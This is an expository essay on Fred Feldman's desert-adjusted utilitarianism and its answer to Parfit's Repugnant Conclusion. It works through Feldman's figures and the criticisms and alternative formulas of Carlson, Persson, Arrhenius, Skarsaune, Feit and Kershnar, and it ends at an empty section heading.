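# Feldman's desert-adjusted utilitarianism and the Repugnant Conclusion

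## The Repugnant Conclusion and Feldman's answer to it

Desert-adjusted utilitarianism is the American philosopher Fred Feldman's theory of what makes one possible world better than another. He calls it justicism. It holds that the value of a person's pleasure depends on both how much the person gets and how much they deserve. In *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (1995), Feldman applied justicism to the Repugnant Conclusion, a problem in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. World A holds ten billion people with very good lives. World Z holds vastly more people, all with lives barely worth living. If we add up the good in each world, a large enough Z comes out better than A, which many philosophers find unacceptable. Feldman answers that Z is a bad world, and so worse than A, because its people get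 far less than they deserve.

### Totalism and the Repugnant Conclusion

The British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the Repugnant Conclusion in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes his wording. The claim is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, we can imagine some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. This assumes that the two populations do not differ in anything else that affects their value.

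A life can be barely worth living because its ecstasies only just outweigh its agonies, or because it is painless and drab. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit asks readers to picture the drab kind in Z, where nobody ever suffers but all they have is "muzak and potatoes".

The Repugnant Conclusion follows from totalism, the view that a world's value is the sum of the values of the lives lived in it. Totalism is attractive at first because, as Feldman (1997) argues in *Justice, desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, all the value in a world seems to belong to someone who lives there, so it is hard to see what the world's value could be except the sum of those shares. The view runs into trouble when populations differ greatly in size, since a world's total can be large merely because very many people live in it.

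A small example (my own calculation) shows this. Ten people with 100 units of pleasure each have a total of 1,000 units, while 1,001 people with one unit each have 1,001. Totalism therefore ranks the second group higher, although each of its members has a hundredth as much pleasure. In general, if *n* people have *h* units each, more than *nh* people with one unit each will have a larger total. Making the first group happier only raises the number of people needed to exceed its total. In Feldman's version, Z contains about a billion billion units of good. If each person in A has 100 units, A contains one trillion, so Z's total is about a million times larger.

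Feldman acknowledges that this arithmetic assumes that a number can represent the value of a life, that we can compare one person's welfare with another's, and that good lives get positive numbers and bad lives negative ones. He leaves out dogs, cats and other sentient animals, mainly to keep the puzzle simple, and considers only worlds with finitely many lives.

Other philosophers came near the problem before Parfit. Henry Sidgwick noted that utilitarians should want the population with the greatest total happiness, which may not be the one with the greatest average happiness. Feldman credits Kevin Moon, then finishing a dissertation at the University of Massachusetts, with finding the essentials of the puzzle in J. M. E. McTaggart's *The Nature of Existence* (1927). McTaggart compared two single lives and held that a low-quality life, if it lasted long enough, would contain more total value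 than a high-quality one. He remarked that certain moralists would find this repugnant.

Many philosophers have responded by giving up totalism, but Feldman did not want to. Parfit had asked how many people there should ever be, and Feldman answered, as a utilitarian, that there should be however many would make the world best. He still evaluated worlds by adding up values, but he changed which values are added.

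### Where justicism came from

Feldman built the theory to answer a different, long-standing objection, that utilitarianism ignores justice because it considers only the amount of welfare, not who gets it. Arrhenius (2007) illustrates this objection with apples in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*. On a standard welfare-counting view, giving one person two apples and another three is exactly as good as giving the first person all five. In *Desert as Fit*, Arrhenius points out a worse consequence, that a utilitarian must abandon an equal distribution for an unequal one whenever doing so raises total welfare even slightly.

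Feldman's remedy, in his 1995 paper "Adjusting Utility for Justice", was to build justice into the value of outcomes. In his introductory comments to a companion essay, *Desert*, he explains that if the value of each pleasure and pain already reflects whether the recipient deserves it, a utilitarian can still hold that we should always make the world as good as we can. The answer to Parfit came afterwards, and Feldman calls it a "happy by-product".

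Feldman traces the underlying ideas to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, particularly to an essay on loving and hating. He draws on Brentano loosely, and could not find one of the views he discusses in Brentano at all, though he found something close to it in G. E. Moore's treatment of retributive punishment in *Principia Ethica*.

Feldman's approach also has a closer precedent in population ethics. At the end of a review essay, McMahan (1981) sketched and rejected a solution to the Repugnant Conclusion on which everyone has a right to at least a certain minimum amount of value. Feldman acknowledges "obvious affinities" between that sketch and his own approach, but he uses desert, which is a broader notion because a person's rights are only one of the things that can affect what the person deserves.

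### What people deserve, and why

*Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, by Feit and Kershnar, gives a rough account of desert. Someone deserves a thing only if it is good or bad in itself, to some extent, that they get it because of something they have or have done, which is called the ground of the desert. Feldman measures desert on the same scale as pleasure, so each person has a receipt (the amount of pleasure or pain they get) and a desert level (the amount they deserve). A desert level can be negative, when someone deserves pain, or neutral, when they deserve neither pleasure nor pain.

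Feldman allows many grounds for desert. Gustaf Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, lists past excess or shortfall of pleasure, moral worth, rights and legitimate claims, and conscientious effort. So past undeserved misery increases what a person deserves now, and past excess pleasure reduces it. Feldman has even argued that people can deserve compensation for injuries they have not yet received.

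The ground of desert that matters most for Parfit's problem is merely being a person. Feldman assumes that everyone deserves some modest level of happiness on that ground alone, and he sets the level at +100. Arrhenius describes this as a reversal of the Christian doctrine of original sin, since people are born with credit instead of guilt. Wrongdoing can later lower a person's desert from this baseline, and suffering harm can raise it.

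Feldman says that the baseline commits him to two controversial doctrines. One is a form of egalitarianism: until people do evil, suffer harms or take more than their fair share, they all deserve the same. This is equality at the start, and it is compatible with people coming to deserve very different amounts. The other is a form of the thesis that persons have moral standing. On Feldman's reading, to have such standing or worth is to deserve some positive amount of good, and a person need do nothing to earn it. (He moves between "being a person" and "being human" in stating this, and the two could come apart.)

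On a familiar view that conflicts with Feldman's, people can deserve things only on account of what they are responsible for. Feit and Kershnar, who take no side, point out that nobody is responsible for having the capacities that make someone a person, such as rationality. On that view, then, nobody deserves anything merely for being a person, and Feldman would lose both the baseline and his answer to Parfit. Arrhenius assumes that the restrictive view is false, and he gives a good example. Someone who contracts a painful disease through no fault of her own can, it seems, deserve an expensive treatment. But the example shows only that we can deserve things without being responsible for what makes us deserve them. It does not show that being a person makes us deserve anything, let alone 100 units. Feit and Kershnar suggest one way to fill the gap. People may begin life already connected to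 values such as empathy and kindness, so that a certain level of well-being is fitting until they cut themselves off from those values.

### The argument in numbers

With the baseline in place, Feldman's argument needs four premises:

1. Everyone in A and everyone in Z deserves 100 units of pleasure.
2. Everyone in A receives 100 units, and a life in which someone deserves 100 and receives 100 contributes 200 to the value of the world.
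3. Everyone in Z receives one unit, and a life in which someone deserves 100 and receives one contributes −49.
4. The value of a world is the sum of what the lives in it contribute.

The figures of 200 and −49 are Feldman's, as Arrhenius reports them. I calculated the totals in the table, assuming that population Z has a billion billion people.

| | World A | World Z |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 billion | 1 billion billion |
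| Pleasure each person deserves | 100 | 100 |
| Pleasure each person receives | 100 | 1 |
| Total pleasure | 1 trillion | 1 billion billion |
| Contribution of each life | 200 | −49 |
| Value of the world under justicism | 2 trillion | −49 billion billion |

Z has a million times as much pleasure as A, but on Feldman's theory it is much worse. Z's large population made it better than A under plain totalism, but now each additional person lowers its value by another 49. No Z of this kind can be as good as A, however many people it contains.

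Feldman's answer depends on each life in Z having a negative value, −49. He shares the summing premise with the plain totalist, and nobody would dispute that deserved happiness is good. If each life in Z instead contributed even three millionths of a unit, a billion billion of them would be worth three trillion, and Z would again be better than A, which is worth two trillion (own calculation). Any positive contribution has this result once the population is large enough. A contribution of exactly zero would block the Repugnant Conclusion, since Z would then be worth nothing, but it would not support Feldman's stronger claim that Z is bad.

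So the exact figures matter little. According to *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2003), Feldman himself describes his numbers as "somewhat arbitrary". It is odd that the very fortunate people of A receive only 100, which is supposed to be a modest level of happiness, but this doesn't undermine the comparison. If they received more, A would be worth more than two trillion, because Feldman holds that pleasure beyond what a person deserves still adds value to the world, though less and less.

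Feldman's answer requires that a person with positive desert and positive pleasure can still make the world worse by living. He needs a principle that yields this result, but the principles behind his figures are less clear than the figures themselves. He also needs the people in Z to deserve much more than they get, so his answer would not apply to a Z whose inhabitants deserve only one unit each.

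### Good for the person, bad for the world

The −49 measures what a life in Z contributes to the value of the world, not how good it is for the person who lives it. Each life in Z is slightly good for that person because it contains one unit of pleasure. Feldman is therefore not saying that the people in Z would be better off not existing. That claim would change Parfit's example, in which their lives are worth living.

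Feit and Kershnar, who are tentatively inclined to accept Feldman's solution, compare two worlds with one inhabitant each. In the "Mismatch World", the inhabitant deserves 20 units of well-being and gets one. In the "Zero World", the inhabitant deserves nothing and gets nothing. On their view, the Zero World can be better, although its inhabitant is less deserving and worse off. They expect resistance to this, which they attribute to confusing how good a world is for its inhabitant with how good it is as a world. The Mismatch World is better for its inhabitant, and someone choosing between the two lives could rationally choose that one. It is worse as a world because its inhabitant gets far less than she deserves.

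This reply is coherent, but whether it persuades readers will depend on what they already think about desert. Those who think a world can be bad only if it is bad for someone will see nothing wrong with the Mismatch World. Feldman and his allies have to say that an injustice can make a world bad even when the person who suffers it has a life worth living.

The distinction also helps answer an objection that Feldman raises against himself. If a person's meagre pleasure is bad for the world, it might seem that someone should kill the person to prevent the evil. Feldman rejects this because the person already exists and deserves 100 units, so killing him would leave him with even less of what he deserves. By Feldman's figures, someone who deserves 100 units and receives nothing contributes −50, which is worse than −49. Once a person exists, then, even a little happiness improves the world as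 well as the person's life. But someone who never exists deserves nothing and contributes nothing, so by the same figures it is better not to create a person who would contribute −49, even though his life would be worth living.

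## How a life's value depends on welfare and desert

Feldman gave six principles, a few figures and some graphs to show how a person's pleasure and desert determine the value of their life, but he never wrote down a formula. His critics found that the principles and the figures conflict. Several of them then tried to repair the theory, mainly to make it favor fairer distributions of happiness. Their versions do this better than Feldman's, but differ on whether a life in Z makes the world worse.

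### Six principles and a curve

In *Desert as Fit*, Arrhenius sets out Feldman's principles, which amount to the following:

1. Positive desert makes pleasure better.
2. Negative desert makes pleasure less good.
3. Neutral desert leaves the goodness of pleasure as it is.
4. Positive desert makes pain worse.
5. Negative desert makes pain less bad.
6. Neutral desert leaves the badness of pain as it is.

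For Feldman, negative desert can reverse a value as well as shrink it, so that a wicked person's pleasure is bad for the world and deserved pain is good. He calls this "transvaluation", and in one example he gives 10 units of deserved pain a value of +2.5. Feit and Kershnar find this unappealing. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* instead keeps the value negative for anyone who deserves to suffer, and makes it least bad when the person suffers exactly as much as they deserve.

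Feldman graphs the value of receiving different amounts of pleasure for a person who deserves 100 units. He states some of the values, but readers have to estimate the value of receiving 50 units by eye. Erik Carlson (1997), in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, reads it as about 60. He notes that Peter Vallentyne (1995), in *Taking Justice Too Seriously*, reads it as 75.

| Pleasure received by someone who deserves 100 | Value for the world |
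|---|---|
| 0 | −50 |
| 1 | −49 |
| 50 | about 60 (Carlson) or 75 (Vallentyne) |
| 100 | 200 |
| A billion billion | perhaps 1,000 |

The curve starts below zero. If it is roughly linear up to 100 units, as Vallentyne's reading suggests, it crosses zero at about 20 units (own calculation). The person's life would then add value to the world only if they received more than about a fifth of what they deserve.

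Feldman uses the flattening of the curve above 100 to answer the reverse of Parfit's puzzle. He imagines a god who can create only one person but can give that person slightly more than a billion billion units of whatever makes life worth living. Plain totalism ranks this world above both A and Z, which Feldman finds preposterous. In the notes to *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, he replies that when someone has vastly more than they deserve, further pleasure adds almost nothing to the value of the world. The one-person world would be wonderful for its inhabitant but worth perhaps 1,000. Six people who each deserved and received 100 units would make a better world, worth 1,200 (own calculation).

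This reply requires the curve to have an upper limit as well as to rise more and more slowly. A square-root curve rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so a large enough pleasure would still make the one-person world better than A. Feldman says only that it would be "reasonable to suppose" that his curve approaches a maximum.

### Merit and fit

Suppose two people each receive one unit of pleasure. One deserves one unit, and Feldman values that life at 2. The other deserves 100, and he values that life at −49. Yet Feldman also holds that positive desert makes pleasure better. Let *V*(*p*, *d*) be the value of a life with receipt *p* and desert level *d*. Arrhenius states the principle exactly: for any fixed positive *p*, *V* increases as *d* increases from zero. *V*(1, 100) must therefore be greater than *V*(1, 1), but Feldman's values for them are −49 and 2.

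Ingmar Persson (1997), in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, traced the trouble to two different ideas. On the merit-idea, a person's pleasure has more value the more the person deserves. On the fit-idea, a life has more value the more closely what the person receives matches what they deserve. Feldman's six principles mostly express the merit-idea, but his answer to Parfit depends on the fit-idea, since the mismatch between receiving 1 and deserving 100 makes a life in Z bad.

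Feldman's answer about the one-person world also depends on the idea of fit. Under the principles, a billion billion units of pleasure would count at face value if the lone inhabitant had neutral desert. Positive desert should make them worth even more, yet he puts the total at about 1,000.

Feldman can be read more charitably. Feit and Kershnar point out that he does not apply the enhancement to every amount of pleasure, and Carlson thinks Feldman's real view is that desert enhances pleasure when people get roughly what they deserve. This reading removes the contradiction. But the restricted principle covers only people whose receipt is close to their desert, so it leaves out the people in Z, whose receipt is far from what they deserve.

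In *Future Generations*, Arrhenius tried replacing the six principles with eight that fit Feldman's examples better. He later stopped talking about enhancement, because on the fit-idea more desert sometimes raises a life's value and sometimes lowers it. If someone receives 10 units, the fit improves as their desert rises from 1 to 10 and worsens as it rises from 10 to 100.

### Carlson's formula

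Carlson proposed two tests for any theory that claims to make utilitarianism just. The first is that if people deserve *n* units in total and there are *n* units to share out, the best distribution should give each person exactly what they deserve. A theory that fails this test sometimes lets us give one person more than they deserve and another less, even though this does not increase total pleasure. The second test is that equally deserving people should get equal shares.

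Feldman's theory fails both. If two people deserve nothing and get neither pleasure nor pain, the outcome is worth zero. It is also worth zero if one gets 10 units of pleasure and the other 10 units of pain, because pleasure and pain count at their unadjusted value when desert is neutral (own example). Feldman could repair this by dropping his two principles about neutral desert, which he later told Arrhenius were confused.

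Feldman's theory has trouble with equal shares because of the shape of its curve. Suppose two people each deserve 100 units of welfare, but there are only 100 to share. Giving everything to one of them is worth 150, which is 200 for that person and −50 for the other. On Carlson's reading of the graph, giving them 50 each is worth only about 120, so the unequal split is better. A person's first 50 units add about 110 to the value of the world and the next 50 add about 140 (own calculation), so it is better to satisfy one person fully before starting on the other. On Vallentyne's reading the two splits are equally good, which is still a failure to favor equal shares. Feit and Kershnar bend the curve the opposite way, so that a unit of welfare adds the most value when it goes to whoever is furthest below what they deserve.

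Carlson's own theory has a separate formula for each side of the desert level:

- If *p* is at least *d*, then *V* = *d* + (*p* − *d*)ᵏ, where *k* is between 0 and 1.
- If *p* is less than *d*, then *V* = *d* − (*d* − *p*)ᵐ, where *m* is greater than 1.

When someone receives exactly what they deserve, their life is worth *d*, the amount deserved. The exponent *k* shrinks any surplus, which is then added to *d*, and the exponent *m* magnifies any shortfall, which is then subtracted. Suppose two people share 12 units, one deserves 10 and the other 2, *k* is ½ and *m* is 2. Giving each what they deserve is worth 12. Giving them six each is worth −2, because the value of the first person's life falls from 10 to −6 while the other's rises only from 2 to 4 (own calculation).

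Carlson acknowledges a small technical flaw in the formula. One to any power is one, so shifting a single unit away from a perfect distribution does not make the outcome worse. He suggests replacing a gap of 1 with a slightly larger number, such as 1.1, and he allows only whole numbers, since the exponents have the wrong effect on fractions.

The formula gives the result Feldman wants for Z, because a person who deserves 100 and receives 1 contributes 100 − 99ᵐ, which is negative for any *m* above about 1.002 and is −49 when *m* is about 1.09. But the formula sets no upper limit on the value of a life. With *k* at ½, a world containing just one person with a little over a trillion trillion units of pleasure would be better than A (own calculations).

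Persson argues that no choice of *m* gives sensible results. If *m* is 2, someone who deserves 10 and receives 6 makes the world worse, by 6 units (own calculation). If *m* is close to 1, inequality hardly matters. For example, if two people each deserve 10, giving 10 to one and nothing to the other is about as good as giving them 4.5 each.

Arrhenius objects that Carlson considers only the size of the gap between what a person receives and what she deserves. Suppose we can give one unit either to someone who has 1 and deserves 2, or to someone who has 99 and deserves 100. Carlson's formula makes the two options equally good, whatever the value of *m*. Arrhenius thinks the first person has the stronger claim, because she has only half of what she deserves, while the second has nearly all of it.

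In *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, Arrhenius admits that Carlson could reply that talk of getting "half of what one deserves" presupposes a scale of desert on which proportions make sense. Arrhenius knew of nobody who had shown how to construct one. Proportions also give strange results. They favour someone who has nothing and deserves 1 over someone who has 1 and deserves 100, and they do not apply to people who deserve nothing, since we cannot divide by zero.

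### Improving the world by making people less deserving

Arrhenius has a more serious objection, which he calls "quite shattering". Carlson's formula implies that we could improve the world by making a virtuous but unlucky person less virtuous. A person who deserves 20 and receives 10 contributes 20 − 10ᵐ, which is less than 10. If they deserved only 10, they would contribute 10. Feldman's figures have the same consequence, since reducing someone's desert from 100 to 1 raises the value of their one unit of pleasure from −49 to 2.

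Skarsaune, in *Deservingness Transfers*, develops the objection with two people on an island, Happy Nasty and Unhappy Nice. We cannot change how happy they are, but we can let Happy Nasty find a copy of *Reasons and Persons* if we also let Unhappy Nice find *The Art of the Deal*. The first book will make her a little more virtuous, and the second will make him a little less so. Skarsaune calculates the result with a function that Bradford Skow (2011) defended in *How to adjust utility for desert*. The value of Happy Nasty's welfare rises from 2.7 to 4.2 and that of Unhappy Nice's falls from 4.0 to 3.7, so the change counts as an improvement. It can even count as better than giving Unhappy Nice a small benefit.

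A defender could add a moral rule against sabotaging other people's virtue. Skarsaune doubts that anyone who adds this rule could keep the simple view that we should bring about the best outcome, because they would struggle to refuse other rules, such as those against theft and promise-breaking. The rule would also leave a milder version of the problem, because parents and teachers would still have reason to focus moral education on naturally cheerful children.

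Someone could avoid the problem by holding that people deserve things only on grounds that others cannot change. Being a person, the ground for Feldman's baseline, seems to be one. Arrhenius accepts that fixed desert levels would escape the objection, though he suspects that personhood comes in degrees. The baseline alone would be enough for Feldman's answer to Parfit, but Feldman also wanted to explain why it matters whether the virtuous or the wicked prosper. For that he needs grounds such as moral worth and effort, which other people can affect.

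### Arrhenius's additive theory

Arrhenius's repair separates pleasure from justice. The value of a life is the sum of its pleasure and its desert value:

*V*(*p*, *d*) = *p* + *D*(*p*, *d*)

Here *D* measures how well what a person receives fits what they deserve. Feldman's −49 is then the sum of 1 for the pleasure and −50 for the mismatch, and his 200 is the sum of 100 for the pleasure and 100 for the perfect fit. Thomas Hurka, another philosopher who writes about desert, favours separating the two values in this way. He argues that when someone suffers a deserved punishment, we should be glad that justice is done and also pained by the suffering, whereas on Feldman's view we should simply be pleased.

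Arrhenius places two conditions on *D*, both of which compare only people who deserve the same amount. First, desert value is higher the closer what a person receives is to what they deserve, and it is the same whether they get a given amount too much or too little. Second, reducing a mismatch by a given amount adds more desert value when the mismatch is larger.

These conditions are enough to pass Carlson's tests. When total pleasure is fixed, only desert value can make one distribution better than another, and each person's desert value is highest when they get exactly what they deserve. When there is too little pleasure to give everyone what they deserve, equally deserving people should get equal shares. Suppose two people deserve 10 units each and there are only 6. Raising someone from 0 to 3 adds more desert value than raising someone from 3 to 6, because the first person starts further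 below what they deserve. Giving each person 3 units is therefore better than giving one person 6 and the other none.

Arrhenius considered extending his theory to people who deserve different amounts. Suppose one person deserves 8 units, another deserves 4, and there are 6 to share. A rule based on the size of each person's shortfall gives them 5 and 1, while a proportional rule gives them 4 and 2. He found problems with both rules and adopted neither, so his theory does not compare a life in which someone deserves 10 with one in which they deserve 20. That is the only reason it does not imply that we can improve the world by making people less virtuous.

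### Comparing people, and rights

Persson thinks that the merit-idea, the fit-idea and a combination of the two are all inadequate, partly because justice involves comparing people with one another. Justicism assesses receipt and desert one person at a time and then adds up the results. Arrhenius replies that this can be enough. If two people deserve ten apples each and there are only ten apples, his theory implies that each should get five, without needing a principle that compares people.

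Hurka thinks this account still leaves something out. If two equally virtuous people both have less than they deserve, but one has more than the other, he thinks that reducing the better-off person to the other's level would make things better in one respect. Feit and Kershnar disagree. They imagine two saints who each deserve 20 units, one of whom gets 8 and the other 4, and they think that lowering the first saint to 4 would not make things better in any respect.

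Arrhenius is inclined to grant Hurka's intuition but thinks it makes no difference in the end. He suggests a further principle, that extra welfare increases the value of a life however much the person already has. Levelling down then always makes things worse overall, even when it improves comparative justice. He admits that people who want the wicked to suffer will reject this principle, because it implies that the world is better when a criminal who already has more welfare than he deserves gets still more.

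Vallentyne objects instead that justice should not be built into the value of outcomes. He starts from the familiar objection that utilitarianism can require us to torture or kill an innocent person whenever others gain more happiness than the victim loses. Adjusting for desert gives the victim's suffering more weight, but large enough gains to others could still outweigh it. Vallentyne would rather rely on rights, which limit what we may do to people. This is a strong objection to justicism as a theory of right action, but it does not help with Parfit's problem, because those limits don't determine whether Z is better than A.

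Vallentyne also worked out a desert-adjusted theory that he thought better than Feldman's, though he did not endorse it. He suggested that people may deserve their first few units of welfare more strongly than later ones. Carlson replied that this theory still fails both of his tests, because it keeps Feldman's principles about neutral desert.

### Fair shares and population size

A theory can pass all these tests and still leave open whether Z is better than A, because the tests concern how to share things among a fixed group of people. Adding the same amount to the value of every life in such a group raises the value of every distribution equally, so the ranking stays the same. But when two populations differ in size, the larger one gains more.

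Arrhenius's conditions on *D* restrict only the differences between lives with the same desert, so we can add any fixed amount to those lives' desert values. If we add 60 to every desert value in Feldman's figures, a life in A rises from 200 to 260, and a life in Z from −49 to 11. With Z's population at a billion billion, A is now worth 2.6 trillion and Z is worth 11 billion billion, so the Repugnant Conclusion returns (own calculation). Requiring a life with no pleasure and no desert to be worth zero would not prevent this, because we could add the 60 only for people who deserve 100.

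Adding Arrhenius's principle that extra welfare always increases a life's value makes matters worse for Feldman, who agrees with it where people have positive desert. The following argument is also the author's own:

1. Someone who deserves 100 and receives 100 contributes 200, by Feldman's figure.
2. If extra welfare always adds value, someone who deserves 100 and receives 199 must contribute more than 200. Since 199 of this is pleasure, the desert value must be more than 1.
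3. Receiving 1 is exactly as far from 100 as receiving 199, so it has the same desert value, again more than 1.
4. Adding the one unit of pleasure, a life in Z must contribute more than 2.

So Feldman cannot keep both 200 and −49 if he accepts Arrhenius's theory with this addition. He could keep −49 by valuing a life in A at less than 149. He could also deny that getting too much is as bad a fit as getting too little. That denial seems reasonable, and Arrhenius mentions a weaker condition for people who accept it.

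The answer about Z therefore depends on which function we choose. Skow complains that our general ideas about desert leave us with too many functions, and his own gives the opposite answer to Carlson's. The formula *d* × ln[(*e*/2)(1 + *p*/*d*)], where ln is the natural logarithm and *e* is about 2.718, reproduces the four values in Skarsaune's example. It assigns about +32 to the life of a person who deserves 100 and receives 1 (own reconstruction and calculation). On that function, Z is better than A, even though the people in Z get a hundredth of what they deserve.

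In *The Mathematics of Desert*, Kershnar and Tooley (2022) try to narrow the choice of equation by listing principles that any correct one must satisfy, then arguing for a set of equations that satisfies them. Such principles support Feldman's answer to Parfit only if they determine how far people's welfare can fall below what they deserve before their lives make the world worse.

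## Whether the Repugnant Conclusion returns when people deserve little

Feldman's answer to Parfit assumes that the people in Z deserve 100 units of pleasure and receive one. If they deserved only one, his theory would value each of their lives at 2. World A is worth two trillion, so a world of such people would be better than A if it had more than a trillion of them. Feldman considers a version with a billion billion people, and Arrhenius reports that he values it at two billion billion, a million times the value of A.

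Several of Feldman's friends raised this objection, and he believes Neil Schaefer was the first. Everyone in the low-desert world gets exactly what they deserve, so by his own principles Feldman cannot say that the world is bad because it is unjust.

### Feldman's two replies

According to *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, Feldman suggests that the low-desert world might be better than A, since it contains no injustice. He also doubts that the description of that world is complete. A person deserves 100 units merely for being a person, so people who deserve only one must have done serious wrong, and the description leaves out the results of their wrongdoing.

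Feit and Kershnar find it implausible that the low-desert world is better than A, and there is a good reason to agree. If Z still seems worse than A when we suppose its people deserve no more than they get, injustice cannot be the only thing that bothered us about Z. Feldman could answer that we find it hard to imagine people who deserve almost nothing, so we keep judging their lives as if they deserved much more. He would then need to show that such people are very unlike the people we normally imagine in Z.

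In a long note to *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Feldman looks at how people might come to deserve so little. One way is to have already received most of what they deserved. Suppose everyone starts out deserving 100 units of pleasure, enjoys 99 of them, and then receives the one they still deserve. With a billion billion people, this world is worth two hundred billion billion. Feldman is "delighted" because he thinks such a world would be extraordinarily good. He is right, but only because each life contains 100 units of pleasure, as much as a life in A. These lives are much better than barely worth living, so this is not an example of the Repugnant Conclusion.

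### Feldman's game

The other way to lose desert is to do wrong. Feldman explores this with a game in which each player starts with a desert level of 100 and the world starts with a value of zero. In each round, every player gives someone either pleasure or pain. The table shows what happens when a player gives *n* units.

| Move | Desert of the player who acts | Desert of the person affected | Value of the world |
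|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure to someone with positive desert | rises by *n*/2 | falls by *n* | rises by 2*n* |
| Pleasure to someone with negative desert | unchanged | unchanged | falls by *n*/2 |
| Pain to someone with positive desert | falls by *n*/2 | rises by *n* | falls by 2*n* |
| Pain to someone with negative desert | unchanged | rises by *n* | unchanged |

Feldman imagines ten players who each inflict 198 units of pain on a deserving person. Each player's desert falls by 99, to 1. They can then give one unit of pleasure each to people who deserve one unit, but this adds only 20 to the value of the world, far less than the pain subtracted from it.

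The publisher's online copy of the note gives the loss from the pain as 5,960. By Feldman's rules it is 2 × 198 × 10, or 3,960. The error overstates the loss by about half, but the corrected figure is still large enough for his purpose. Each player lowers the world's value by 396 units and then raises it by two, a net loss of 394. A billion billion players would make the world worse by 394 billion billion units (own calculation).

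Feldman also overlooks his rule that pain raises the victim's desert, which prevents the attacks from producing a low-desert world. If each player is attacked once, everyone loses 99 units of desert as an attacker, gains 198 as a victim, and ends up deserving 199. If the victims are outsiders who also started at 100, the players do fall to 1, but the world also contains ten victims who have each suffered 198 units of pain and deserve 298.

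This second mistake spoils Feldman's example but helps his case. Under his rules, a unit of pain inflicted on a deserving player lowers the attacker's desert by half a unit and raises the victim's by a whole one, so the group as a whole comes to deserve more. The group's total desert falls only when players give pleasure to deserving players, and then by half a unit for each unit given. For everyone to go from 100 to 1, the players must therefore receive an average of at least 198 units of pleasure each, even after we subtract any pain. A group that starts at 100 and plays only among itself can never become a world of people who deserve little and have had little. (This calculation is the author's own, and it leaves out moves that affect people who deserve exactly zero, for whom Feldman gives no full rules.)

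The result depends on the rates Feldman chose, which he does not defend. Suppose an attacker lost two units of desert for each unit of pain inflicted, and the victim still gained one. If every player inflicted 99 units and suffered 99, everyone would deserve 1. But if each then received one unit of pleasure, each would have 98 more units of pain than pleasure over a lifetime (own example). Those lives would not be worth living, so this population would not be Parfit's Z either.

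The game has two weaknesses that matter more than Feldman's arithmetic. One is its scoring. Giving one unit of pleasure to someone who deserves 100 raises the value of the world by 2, so if everyone in the original Z received one unit, Z would score two billion billion and rank above A (own calculation). In his answer to Parfit, Feldman values those same lives at −49 each. He calls the game very simplified, and it does show that wrongdoing can make the world worse, but we cannot use its scores to compare A with Z.

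The other weakness is that hurting someone is the only wrongdoing that lowers a player's desert. Feldman counts moral worth and conscientious effort among the grounds of desert, and people can fall short in both without harming anyone. Feit and Kershnar, who think desert depends partly on a person's values, describe two equally vicious criminals. One orders a murder by telephone, while the other wants to do the same but keeps quiet because he suspects that the FBI is listening. They think the first deserves punishment that the second does not, but on their view the second man's cruelty can still lower what he deserves, although he has hurt nobody. A low-desert world might contain vast numbers of people like him, who would be cruel if they could but never get the chance, and their wrongdoing would have no bad results that could be missing from the description.

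Feldman concludes that if everyone in a world deserves one unit and gets one, it is hard to see how that world could seem very bad to us and yet have an extremely high value on his theory. A world of harmless but vicious people who have nothing except muzak and potatoes seems to be a counterexample. Feldman could reply that a lifetime of vice without victims is not enough to reduce someone's desert from 100 to 1. But he would then need to say how much each kind of fault reduces desert, and his theory does not.

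### Creatures that deserve little

Feit and Kershnar avoid the question of wrongdoing by allowing the inhabitants of Z to be creatures that are not persons. The baseline of 100 applies only to persons, so these creatures could deserve very little without having done anything wrong. If each deserves a tiny amount of well-being and receives exactly that, each life adds a little value to the world. The result, which Feit and Kershnar call the Modified Repugnant Conclusion, is that for any ten billion people who deserve and receive a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members deserve and receive lives barely worth living.

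Feit and Kershnar also say that only morally responsible beings can have positive or negative desert, so on their view simple creatures deserve nothing. The problem remains, because Feit and Kershnar hold that well-being is good even when its recipient has neutral desert, and Feldman's original principles count such pleasure at face value. Each creature with one unit of pleasure would then contribute 1 instead of 2, so it would take just over two trillion of them to outweigh A (own calculation).

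Feldman could not avoid this for long by ignoring animals, since he says that a fuller account of his theory would include them. Vessel (2021), in *Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism, People, and Animals*, has since used the theory to explore how individual people and animals rank morally. Feldman could give animals their own baseline, but it would have to be high. A small, simple creature might enjoy only one or two units in its best possible life. To make its existence bad for the world, Feldman would have to say that it deserves far more than it could ever enjoy.

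Feit and Kershnar consider two ways to avoid their modified conclusion. They first suggest that A may contain higher goods, such as friendship, that no amount of mere sensual pleasure can outweigh. People may need friendship to be as deserving and fulfilled as those in A, while the creatures in the new Z may have none. Feit and Kershnar reject this solution because a life with friendship can also be barely worth living if it contains a great deal of misery and wrongdoing. They would also like to believe that the value of a world depends only on desert and well-being, which leaves no room for friendship as a separate good.

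They prefer the solution in which each additional creature in the new Z adds less value than the one before, so that the total never passes a certain limit. This seems to give identical lives different values, depending on whether a creature comes first or millionth. They answer that the lives themselves are equally valuable, but that a smaller share of each additional life's value counts towards the value of the world.

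This avoids the modified conclusion, but only by giving up totalism, which Feldman wanted to keep. It also makes desert much less necessary. Suppose each life counts for two trillionths less than the one before. If every creature in the new Z has a value of 2, their total can never exceed one trillion, while A is still worth about 1.98 trillion. But the same weights also rank A above Z without desert. If we count only pleasure, A is worth about 0.99 trillion and Z can never exceed 0.5 trillion (own calculations). Someone who accepts such weights already has an answer to Parfit, and would need desert only to explain why the original Z is bad and not merely less good than A.

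### Which other things must be equal

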